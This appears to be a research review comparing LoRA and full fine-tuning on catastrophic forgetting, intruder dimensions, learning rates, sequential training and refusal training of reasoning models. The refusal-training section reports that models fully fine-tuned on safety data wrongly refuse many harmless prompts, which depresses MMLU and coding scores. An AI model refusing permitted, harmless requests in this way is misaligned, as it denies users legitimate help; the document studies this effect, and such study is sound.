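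LoRA produced intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256, and in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, which make it easier for a direction to count as an intruder. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. Five seeds for the adapter's starting values gave nearly the same counts.

LoRA and full fine-tuning differed least on code. Shuttleworth and colleagues found similar numbers of intruder dimensions in the two methods when they counted across all the directions in each matrix, not just the top ten. Biderman and colleagues found LoRA's largest retention advantage on code, so intruder counts can't account for that advantage.

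### Forgetting at equal accuracy

The table gives the accuracy of the RoBERTa models on the tasks they were trained for. The LoRA ranges cover six ranks from 1 to 64. Alpha is twice the rank in one set of runs and fixed at 8 in the other.

| Task | Full, first set | LoRA, alpha = 2r | Full, second set | LoRA, alpha = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 87.5% | 86.8–87.4% | 86.2% | 86.0–86.7% |
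| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 94.4% | 94.2–94.7% | 94.6% | 93.6–94.8% |
| QQP (are two questions the same?) | 91.5% | 90.4–90.9% | 91.5% | 90.5–91.2% |
| WinoGrande (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 65.8% | 62.1–65.5% | 62.5% | 61.7–66.1% |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 65.0% | 61.7–66.1% | 65.5% | 65.1–68.5% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 68.9% | 68.2–69.3% | 66.9% | 65.8–67.1% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning reach similar accuracy on four tasks but differ more on WinoGrande and SIQA. With alpha set to twice the rank, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six tasks, measured by loss on pretraining text. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that LoRA forgets less even when it has learned as much. The evidence for this comes from the RoBERTa experiments, because many of the LLaMA2-7B LoRA checkpoints had learned less than their fully fine-tuned counterparts.

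The main runs used one learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, for all the full fine-tuning models. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that well-chosen full fine-tuning checkpoints of GPT-2 small beat LoRA on both learning and retention, so a lower rate might have removed the difference here too.

### Alpha and the learning rate

LoRA's advantage depended on alpha. Setting alpha to 8 instead of twice the rank left task accuracy about the same, but intruders appeared at every rank, including rank 64, where the higher alpha had produced few or none. High-rank adapters also forgot much more of the pretraining text with alpha at 8. Shuttleworth and colleagues estimated how many directions each update effectively used on MNLI. Full fine-tuning used more than 400, while a rank-768 adapter used more than 100 with alpha at twice the rank and fewer than 50 with alpha at 8.

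The two sets of runs may have differed in learning rate as well as alpha. The main runs kept the product of alpha and the learning rate at 0.0024. Under this rule, a rank-64 adapter trains at a learning rate of about 0.000019 when alpha is 128 and at 0.0003 when alpha is 8, which is 16 times higher. Thinking Machines show that with Adam, the optimiser used here, the size of the first changes to the model depends, for a given random start, on alpha times the learning rate of matrix B, but the time matrix A takes to move away from its starting values depends on A's own learning rate. If the same rule applied to both sets of runs, the models changed equally fast at first, but A adapted to the task much sooner when alpha was 8.

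That could be why the update is concentrated in fewer directions. In a separate experiment, Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A at random values and trained only B, and strong intruders became much rarer. The two sets of runs also differ in their full fine-tuning results, with WinoGrande scores of 65.8% and 62.5%, for example. Alpha can't explain that difference, because full fine-tuning doesn't use it. Random variation might, but the difference still makes the comparison less controlled than it looks.

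Choosing alpha by task loss might not select the setting that retains more base-model behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues got their lowest validation loss with alpha at 32 in every case they tested, while the rule of setting alpha to twice the rank would give 128 at their default rank of 64.

Shuttleworth and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a rank-8 adapter on MNLI at several learning rates and keeping everything else the same. After five epochs the models had similar accuracy, but those trained at higher rates had more intruder dimensions and had forgotten more. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Models trained at rates below those in the sweep learned more slowly and had difficulty reaching the same accuracy.

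Across the checkpoints in this experiment, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting and −0.34 with test accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.218), but that p-value corresponds to only 15 checkpoints, so a moderate relation could have gone undetected. For the LLaMA2-7B models, the number of intruders correlated less strongly with forgetting, at 0.59, and again had no significant correlation with accuracy.

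Longer training and higher learning rates increase both intruder dimensions and forgetting, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. The correlation of 0.971 therefore doesn't show that intruder dimensions cause forgetting.

### Shrinking the intruders

To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of intruders in models that had finished training. In every matrix that had an intruder, they took the strongest one, with strength σᵢ and directions uᵢ and vᵢ, and replaced the matrix with

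$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Here W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW is the change from fine-tuning. With λ = 1 the fine-tuned model is unchanged, with λ = 0 the intruder disappears, and with λ = 0.3 the intruder keeps 30% of its strength. The table shows the effect of λ = 0.3, with accuracy as a percentage of the fine-tuned model's accuracy and forgetting as a percentage of the rise in pretraining loss that fine-tuning caused.

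| Model and task | LoRA rank | Change in accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 8 | −1.9% | −23.1% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 8 | −1.0% | −15.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | −4.3% | −12.8% |

In the best case, the cut reduced the rank-256 mathematics model's forgetting by a third and its accuracy by only 0.1%. The rank-16 model trained on the same data lost 15% of its accuracy, so its intruder dimensions held much of what it had learned. A milder cut, at λ = 0.7, was safer. It reduced the same rank-16 model's forgetting by 28.2% and its accuracy by 2.7%, and it reduced forgetting in RoBERTa fine-tuned on QQP by 33.2% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

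To test whether shrinking any strong direction would have the same effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank a neighbouring original direction of similar strength. Forgetting rose, and accuracy fell more sharply than when they shrank the intruders. Strengthening the intruders also increased forgetting, while accuracy stayed fairly flat.

These experiments show that intruders in LoRA models do damage, and that the model can often still do its task when they are weakened. But the control doesn't show that intruders do damage because they are new directions. It weakened a neighbouring direction that belonged to the base model, which was bound to harm base-model knowledge. Shrinking an intruder partly undoes the fine-tuning, which could reduce forgetting whether or not the direction is new. A stricter control would remove an equally large part of the fine-tuning change that wasn't an intruder.

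Intruder dimensions also can't explain why full fine-tuning forgets, since it produced almost none of them and still forgot more than LoRA in the main comparison. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest choosing between two equally accurate models by taking the one with fewer intruders. That makes sense for two LoRA models, but using it to choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning on their own six tasks would have meant taking the model that forgot more. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for task performance: a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base had among the fewest intruders but generalised worst on a grammar task. Counting intruders also ignores how much of the update they hold. According to *VeFA* (2025), this can be a large share even in a layer with a moderate number of them.

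### How strong an update has to be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate when an intruder should appear. They multiply a trained adapter by a number s, so that s = 1 is the adapter as trained, and predict that the first intruder in a matrix appears at

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{(\alpha/r)\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

where σ₁(BA) is the strength of the adapter's strongest direction. The threshold θ̄ depends only on the original matrix. For a square matrix with p singular values it is

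$$\bar\theta = \left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}\right]^{-1}$$

with z slightly above the largest singular value. Every term in the average is at least 1/z, so the threshold can't exceed z. A new direction can therefore reach the top of the list before it is stronger than everything in the original matrix. The derivation assumes that the new direction has no special relation to the old ones, and intruders from real adapters appeared somewhat earlier than it predicts.

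The same recipe, rank-256 adapters trained on mathematics, produced intruders in 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B but in none of those in OLMo-2-7B. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B spread its change over roughly 350 to 400 directions. The strongest new direction had a median strength below 1% of the threshold, although LoRA reached similar task performance with a change of comparable size.

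In a control closer to the missing one, Xie and Alanwar strengthened the adapter either only in layers past the threshold or only in the other layers, keeping the total added change equal. In Mistral, with the adapter at twice its trained strength, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers past the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened the others. In Qwen and Llama, strengthening the layers past the threshold did only about 1.5 times as much damage as strengthening the others. The location of the change clearly matters, but the Mistral figure of 9,340 comes from a model that had already stopped working.

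Lowering the learning rate fixed much of the problem in ordinary use. Halving the rate for Mistral cut the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27% and reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. On HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, it rose from 53.4% to 59.0%, still below the 62.6% measured before fine-tuning. Qwen was already far below its thresholds and gained little from the same change. Reducing alpha by the same factor in every layer worked about as well as setting it layer by layer, so the overall strength of the update seems to matter more than how each intruder is treated.

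### Training on one task after another

If each round of LoRA training adds intruder dimensions, several rounds should do more damage than one. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, starting with MNLI and ending with FEVER. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on MNLI at first, but LoRA's accuracy on earlier tasks then fell faster at every rank. The lowest ranks, which had the most intruder dimensions, did worst. LoRA added more of these dimensions with each task, while full fine-tuning preserved most of the original structure.

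Pandey (2026) found the opposite in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*. Pandey trained BERT-base, a model of similar size and type, on four tasks in this order: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST-2 (whether a review is positive). Pandey measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the first three tasks between the end of each task's training and the end of the sequence. Across five seeds, it was 19.9 percentage points for full fine-tuning and 0.6 for LoRA.

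However, LoRA's final accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5% for full fine-tuning. Adding back the accuracy each method lost to forgetting gives its average accuracy on the tasks just after training on each. This was about 79% for full fine-tuning and about 60% for LoRA, so the two methods were far from matched.

LoRA may have learned almost nothing. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists the share of each label in the validation sets of these tasks. Always predicting the most common label would score 52.7% on RTE, 68.4% on MRPC, 69.1% on CoLA and 50.9% on SST-2, an average of 60.3%, which is slightly more than LoRA achieved. An average can hide a gain on one task and a loss on another, but a model that mostly predicts one label has learned little that it could later forget.

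A longer run with two more tasks supports the same conclusion. Pandey reports that LoRA's average forgetting in that run was 5.6 points, but accuracy on MRPC fell by between 35.8 and 37.5 points. Switching from always giving MRPC's more common label to always giving the less common one would lower accuracy by 36.8 points.

The likeliest cause is the learning rate. The table compares the two set-ups.

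| | Shuttleworth and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA learning rate, rank 8 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Full fine-tuning learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Matrices with adapters | all except the embeddings | attention query and value |
| Epochs per task | up to 5 | 3 |
| Steps on SST-2 | up to about 21,000 | 375 |
| Output layer when testing old tasks | retrained for each task | not retrained |

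Pandey lists the same learning rate for every run. Thinking Machines warn in their LoRA guide that people often make the mistake of keeping the same rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA. The tenfold difference also holds for at least one model of this type in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares the methods at sorting safe prompts from unsafe ones. The best rate there was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. Pandey also used few training steps and put adapters only on attention matrices, which would limit LoRA's learning further.

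The output layer turns the model's internal signals into a label. Pandey's count of trainable parameters is consistent with a single two-way output layer. If all four tasks shared that layer, training on film reviews could change what its two outputs meant for grammar. The fully fine-tuned model might then score badly on grammar even if its other layers still held the relevant information. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a new output layer for each task before testing, so their tests measured whether the model still held that information.

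Pandey offers another explanation, that LoRA protects earlier tasks by keeping most weights frozen. Training only the last of BERT's 12 layers caused 13.2 points of forgetting, and freezing the attention part of that layer as well reduced this to 5.2. But training just the output layers gave 3.1, and LoRA on all layers gave 2.6, so LoRA behaved much like training the output layers without adapters. Freezing more weights may reduce forgetting mainly by reducing learning.

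Stronger evidence for LoRA comes from a larger model. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* reports training Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in sequence, beginning with recognising what a customer wants. A model trained on that task alone scored 99.5 on it. After training on all four, the fully fine-tuned model scored 25.9 on the first task and the LoRA model scored 78.6. That score shows that LoRA had learned the task, so a failure to learn it can't explain LoRA's advantage. *GeRe* (2025) also found less forgetting with LoRA over a sequence of 15 tasks, using adapters that trained only 0.042% of the parameters.

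These comparisons don't show how much each method had learned when it was tested. In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) address this by measuring forgetting when each method first reaches a given level of performance on the new task. They solve the equations for a small two-layer network that learns two artificial tasks in turn. LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning if the first task ends before the network's internal units have specialised in that task's features. If the first task ends later, LoRA reuses the specialised units and forgets just as much as full fine-tuning.

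This theory allows LoRA's advantage to disappear but doesn't predict the reversal that Shuttleworth and colleagues saw. It also predicts that forgetting grows with rank, whereas the lowest ranks forgot most in their sequential training. At rank 8, their LoRA runs used 15 times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and at rank 1 they used 120 times. Their MNLI sweep showed that LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning when its learning rate is high enough, so these rates may have contributed as much to the reversal as the repeated merging of adapters. The customer-support result in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) makes it unlikely that LoRA is always worse in sequential training.

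## Refusal training with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

Refusal can also be the task a model is fine-tuned on. Training a model to reason through hard problems often makes it more willing to answer harmful requests, so a developer may add refusal training afterwards. This can weaken the model's reasoning, just as fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, and Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found that LoRA can teach refusal about as well as full fine-tuning while preserving much more of a model's other abilities.

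Both studies match models on safety scores rather than loss. A safety score is the share of harmful prompts that get a safe reply. Once a model refuses nearly all harmful prompts, more training can keep changing its weights without raising the score. Two models with equal scores may therefore have moved very different distances from the base model.

### Reasoning lost through safety training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Safety Tax*. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. In their DirectRefusal dataset, every answer starts with the thought "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Training on DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%. It also cut average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the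 40.8% scored by the ordinary Qwen assistant from which s1.1-32B was built.

A second dataset, SafeChain, contains answers with long reasoning about each request before the refusal. Training on it lowered accuracy less, to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the prompts.

### LoRA on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the DirectRefusal training on smaller models, using Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. All had learned to reason by training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Full fine-tuning ran for 5 epochs and LoRA for 10, with a checkpoint saved after each epoch. The main LoRA runs used rank 1, the lowest possible, and adapted only the feed-forward matrices.

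To measure safety, they gave each model 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and had Llama Guard, a classifier model, judge the replies. They repeated the measurement on BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts, and saw the same pattern. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They averaged accuracy over eight attempts at each question.

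Full fine-tuning made the models safe but clearly worse at reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best LoRA checkpoints were about 3 percentage points less safe than full fine-tuning but scored higher than the base model on every reasoning test. For the 14-billion-parameter model, LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning and slightly worse at reasoning than the base model.

The apparent gains over the base model may be noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives a score a standard error of up to 9 points. Picking the best of ten checkpoints on the same tests also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance.

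Models trained with LoRA still lost some reasoning ability. The 14-billion-parameter model scored below the base model on AIME and on the harder versions of both programming tests, and one version of the paper also reports a shortfall for the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA. The 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning scores hardly changed between ranks 1 and 8, but at rank 64 its GPQA score dropped noticeably and the model was less safe. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that adapters of intermediate rank are harder to optimise.

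### LoRA on ordinary assistants

Mou and colleagues trained assistants that had no special reasoning training. Their safety data consisted of about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's defences) from SafeEdit, paired with safe answers. They ran full fine-tuning either on this data alone or on a mixture with 12,000 general examples from OpenOrca, and ran LoRA only on the safety data. The learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA.

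In the table, attack success is the share of WildJailbreak test prompts that got an unsafe reply, so lower is better. Higher is better on MMLU and on MATH-500, a test of competition mathematics.

| Model and test | Base model | Full, safety data | Full, mixed data | LoRA, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | 40.05% | 0.05% | 16.25% | 7.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 70.4% | 67.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
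| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 71.2% | 60.4% | 61.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | 18.30% | 0.05% | 15.30% | 0.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 54.5% | 9.3% | 63.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 45.8% | 32.6% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B, attack success | 56.70% | 0.00% | 29.35% | 7.15% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 56.8% | 6.3% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 10.0% | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.6% |
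| Qwen2.5-14B, attack success | 29.55% | 0.10% | 14.50% | 6.10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 75.5% | 45.2% | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH-500 | 74.8% | 59.4% | 65.4% | 71.0% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning match most closely on safety for Llama trained on safety data alone, where both brought attack success below 0.5%. Llama then scored 45.6% on MATH-500 with LoRA and 32.6% with full fine-tuning. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates conversations from 1 to 10, its score fell from 7.43 to 7.31 with LoRA and to 6.06 with full fine-tuning. The safety match is looser for the other three models, where full fine-tuning reduced attack success to about zero and LoRA reduced it to 6 to 8%.

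Adding general examples to full fine-tuning restored most of the MMLU scores but reduced safety. Compared with this mixture, LoRA without general data had lower attack success in all four models and better mathematics scores in three, but worse MMLU scores in three. These comparisons change both the data and the method, and no LoRA run used mixed data, so the two effects can't be separated.

How closely LoRA matched full fine-tuning on safety also depended on the training objective. Mou and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe one. When they trained Llama with DPO on safety data alone, attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time under LoRA and 6.5% under full fine-tuning. LoRA again kept far more of the MMLU score, 54.4% against 11.8%, but it had also learned less from the safety training.

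### Wrong refusals counted as lost ability

Llama's 9.3% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so lost knowledge alone can't explain it. The test counts an answer only if the reply starts with the correct letter, so a refusal scores zero. The same model still solved 66.3% of the HumanEval problems, against 68.6% before training. When the training data included general examples, its MMLU score rose above the base model's. Mou and colleagues read replies and found that models fully fine-tuned on safety data often refused harmless instructions. Such refusals probably caused much of the MMLU drop.

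Something similar affects the programming scores in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's study. The usual test software starts each of the model's replies with a phrase that leads into a Python script. They removed this phrase, partly because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often refuse. The scores now better reflect what a user would see, but a low score can result from refusals even if the model can still program.

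Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured wrong refusals directly using XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. The base model, s1.1-7B, wrongly refused none of these prompts, but it refused about half after full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal. The researchers did not test LoRA models this way, so the evidence that full fine-tuning causes more wrong refusals than LoRA still comes from reading replies.

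### Refusal in a few directions

Both 2025 studies attribute LoRA's advantage to the fact that it can change a weight matrix in only a few directions. That may be enough for learning to refuse, whereas full fine-tuning also changes the matrix in many other directions that reasoning depends on.

The rank experiments fit this account. Rank 1 was enough for strong refusal, and adapting only the up-projection, one of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer, worked about as well as adapting all three. The changes from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of 40 to 100 in most layers, so they were spread over roughly that many directions. But DirectRefusal is an unusually simple dataset in which every answer opens with the same thought. A single direction may be enough to produce that thought but not to judge difficult requests.

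Looking for a geometric explanation, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each weight change with those of the original matrix. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts refusal in a space nearly at right angles to the one the model already uses.

A similarity below 0.1 is weak evidence for this, since random directions would usually score that low too. The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting were also unlike the original directions, though those were output directions. The changes in the model's internal signals are better evidence. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it shifted the signals less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

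Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA updates overlap with the original weights only slightly less than full fine-tuning updates do. They then tried to reduce the overlap further, by penalising it during training or by removing the overlapping part of the finished update. Removing it helped a little on AIME and GPQA but not consistently on programming. If overlap were the main cause of lost reasoning ability, these changes should have helped more reliably.

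Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, offer evidence against a separate place for safety in the weights. In five Llama and Qwen models, they took the strongest directions of the weight change from safety training. Later fine-tuning on either mathematics or harmful answers was more effective when restricted to these directions than when restricted to random ones. When they removed these directions from an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. The directions therefore seem to matter for learning in general. This doesn't rule out a small refusal update that leaves reasoning intact, but it makes a clean separation unlikely. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal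 in activations, the model's internal signals, but strengthening any of them increased right and wrong refusals in much the same proportion.

### A linear model of the difference

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also work out the idea mathematically for a linear model that has learned an old task from one set of input directions and then learns a new task from an orthogonal set. The new task's inputs contain weak noise along the old directions, which the old weights turn into small errors. If full fine-tuning runs until the loss can fall no further, it removes these errors by erasing the old weights, and the model completely forgets the old task.

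An adapter with just enough rank for the new task has no directions left over for erasing the old one. Let r be the adapter's rank, r_new the rank that the new task needs, and C the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Under their assumptions, the loss on the old task after LoRA training satisfies

$$L_{\text{old}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}} + \text{a small term}$$

where d_old is the effective number of directions the old task uses. With 4 spare directions and d_old = 40, LoRA loses at most about a tenth of what full fine-tuning loses. This agrees with the damage seen at rank 64. The theory also sets a limit in the other direction, because an adapter with too little rank can't learn the new task.

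The result depends on training to the end. Suppose the new task's signal has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.01, and the step size is 0.1. Each step of full fine-tuning then shrinks the error in the new task's weights by 20% and the old weights by 0.2%. After 20 steps, 1.2% of the new task's error remains, while the old weights keep 96% of their original size. In this model, stopping full fine-tuning once the new task is learned causes very little forgetting.

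### How well full fine-tuning was tuned

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, the rate Huang and colleagues had used for full fine-tuning. LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does, so full fine-tuning probably changed the model more than necessary. Checkpoints after every epoch help, but even the first came after a full pass through the training data.

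Mou and colleagues' tenfold ratio is fairer because they took retention into account. They chose it after seeing that high learning rates caused forgetting in full fine-tuning and that low ones made LoRA learn slowly. Their full fine-tuning rate was a fiftieth of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's, and it still damaged mathematical performance. But they report only final models, and in three of the four, full fine-tuning on safety data made the model much safer than LoRA did. Neither study reports full fine-tuning at several learning rates with safety held equal, which would be the direct way to tune for retention.

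Much shorter training may have been enough. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the average safety score of s1.1-7B from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for 1,000 examples. In a separate series, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 600 lowered reasoning accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. They did not report how much reasoning accuracy the ten-example model kept.

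Changing the training data also reduced the damage to reasoning. Before training, the base model rewrote the DirectRefusal answers in its own words. With the same full fine-tuning recipe, the rewritten answers gave an average reasoning accuracy of 48.7% instead of 18.5%, and a safety score of 96.3% instead of 99.5%. The base model had scored 57.8% on reasoning.

On the rewritten data, LoRA with its frozen weights stored at lower precision did better still, scoring 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety. On the original data, the same LoRA settings left every refusal score identical to the base model's, which suggests a fault in that run. Of the comparisons Xie and colleagues provide, the one on rewritten data is the most closely matched on safety, but full fine-tuning used five times LoRA's learning rate, whereas it would usually use a tenth of LoRA's rate.

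## Learning rate at equal training loss: four one-billion-parameter models

In many comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning, the learning rate may explain part of the difference in retention. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, kept the method the same and changed the learning rate. Among copies of a model with the same training loss, those trained at higher rates kept less of the base model's general ability.

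### One dataset, several learning rates

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned the roughly one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3 on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies. They used ordinary SFT on the preferred replies.

All runs used AdamW with batches of 256 examples and no weight decay. The learning rate rose during the first 20 steps and then stayed constant. Most recipes lower it gradually instead, which makes the rate at each step depend on the planned length of the run, so two checkpoints with equal loss could be at different points in their schedules. Each run continued until validation loss had not improved at three checks, 500 steps apart, or until it reached 30,000 steps.

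Retention was the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. Three of them, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the hard version of ARC, also appeared in Biderman and colleagues' experiments. The others were the easy version of ARC, SciQ, which is another science test, and PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks. Each prompt included five solved examples before the question, and the model's answer was the option with the lowest perplexity, adjusted for length. With this scoring, a model can't lose points by refusing or by answering in the wrong format, problems that had distorted some of the scores after refusal training.

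Every fine-tuned model scored below its base model. Rofin and colleagues plotted accuracy against training loss over each run, and at the same loss, higher learning rates gave lower accuracy. In runs on a second dataset, Tülu 3, accuracy fell quickly at the start and then stayed mostly flat, even as training loss kept falling. Part of the drop from the base model may come from the test format, because the fine-tuned models saw the questions inside a chat template and the base models did not. The format can't easily explain the differences between learning rates, since all the fine-tuned models used the template.

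Rofin and colleagues match the runs on training loss, the weakest kind of match, because they want to compare solutions that do equally well on the objective the optimiser is given. They say they can't advise on how to balance forgetting against performance on new examples. A run of 30,000 steps uses about 7.7 million examples, many times the number in Anthropic-HH, so memorised replies may account for some of a late checkpoint's low loss. Two runs with equal training loss could then have different validation losses. This is less of a concern early in each curve, when the model has seen few examples more than once and has had little chance to memorise them.

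The constant schedule may also make high learning rates look worse than they are in ordinary use. At a high constant rate, the weights keep overshooting, which keeps the training loss high. Lowering the rate near the end usually removes some of this excess loss without moving the weights much further. A high-rate run that ends this way, as is normal, might therefore reach the same loss with less forgetting than these curves show.

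Rofin and colleagues argue that larger weight changes can't trivially explain the gap, because runs with the same training loss have made equal progress on the objective. But their weights can still have moved different distances. In the two-weight example, (1, 2) and (−50, 53) both fit the task perfectly, though the second is much further from the base weights (0, 1). The weights of the models trained at high learning rates may simply have moved further. A sweep of tiny models trained to a fixed target loss tests this possibility directly.

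### Measuring the change in internal representations

To see what had changed inside the models, Rofin and colleagues compared their activations. At each layer a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Collecting these lists for many tokens gives a matrix X, and after subtracting the average, its singular value decomposition gives the directions along which the activations vary most. The k strongest directions form the rows of a matrix Q. The mean principal angle compares these directions in the base model with those in the fine-tuned model:

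$$\mathrm{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\left(\sigma_i\left(Q_{\text{base}}Q_{\text{FT}}^\top\right)\right)$$

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. The largest is the cosine of the smallest angle between any direction in the first set's span and any direction in the second's. The next is the cosine of the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. For example, if two planes in three-dimensional space share a line and one is tilted by 60 degrees around it, their principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The mean is 30 degrees, or about 0.52 radians.

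Identical models have a mean principal angle of zero, but different models can too. Fine-tuning could rotate the activations within the same plane, or stretch them along one of the existing directions, without moving the plane, and the angle would still be zero. Rofin and colleagues therefore checked the measure on Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into thousands of more specific features. The distance between the base and fine-tuned models' features correlated almost perfectly with the mean principal angle.

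The angles grew throughout fine-tuning, and at any fixed training loss they were larger for higher learning rates. The order was the same in all four models and on both datasets. So the high-rate models had moved further from the base model in their representations as well as in their test scores. Rofin and colleagues attribute the forgetting to this drift, based on the agreement between the two measurements. They did not reverse the drift in a finished model to see whether its old abilities came back, as Shuttleworth and colleagues had done by shrinking intruder dimensions.

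### Why large steps cause more drift

The runs separated early. In OLMo 1, the angle rose quickly during the first steps and was soon larger for the higher rates, while the training losses stayed close together. Rofin and colleagues examined the first 100 steps by looking at what happens part of the way through each one. If a step moves the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, they evaluated the models with weights

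$$(1-a)\,\theta_t + a\,\theta_{t+1}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

As *a* increased, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The loss also fell, but on average by less for each additional unit of distance. A longer step therefore causes more drift per unit of loss reduction.

As a simple example, suppose a step of size s reduces the loss by s − 0.5s² and causes s units of drift.

| Step size | Loss reduction | Drift | Drift per unit of loss reduction |
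|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 4 |

Ten steps of size 0.1 reduce the loss by 0.95 and cause 1 unit of drift. At the size-1 step's ratio of drift to loss reduction, the same reduction would cause 1.9 units. A step of size 1.5 has an even worse ratio because it overshoots the lowest point, after which the loss rises again.

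The example assumes that the curve is the same at every step and that the drift from each step adds up. In a real run, later steps can partly undo earlier ones, so the total drift may be much smaller than that sum. The measurements explain why the runs begin to separate, but they can't predict how far apart the models will be after thousands of steps.

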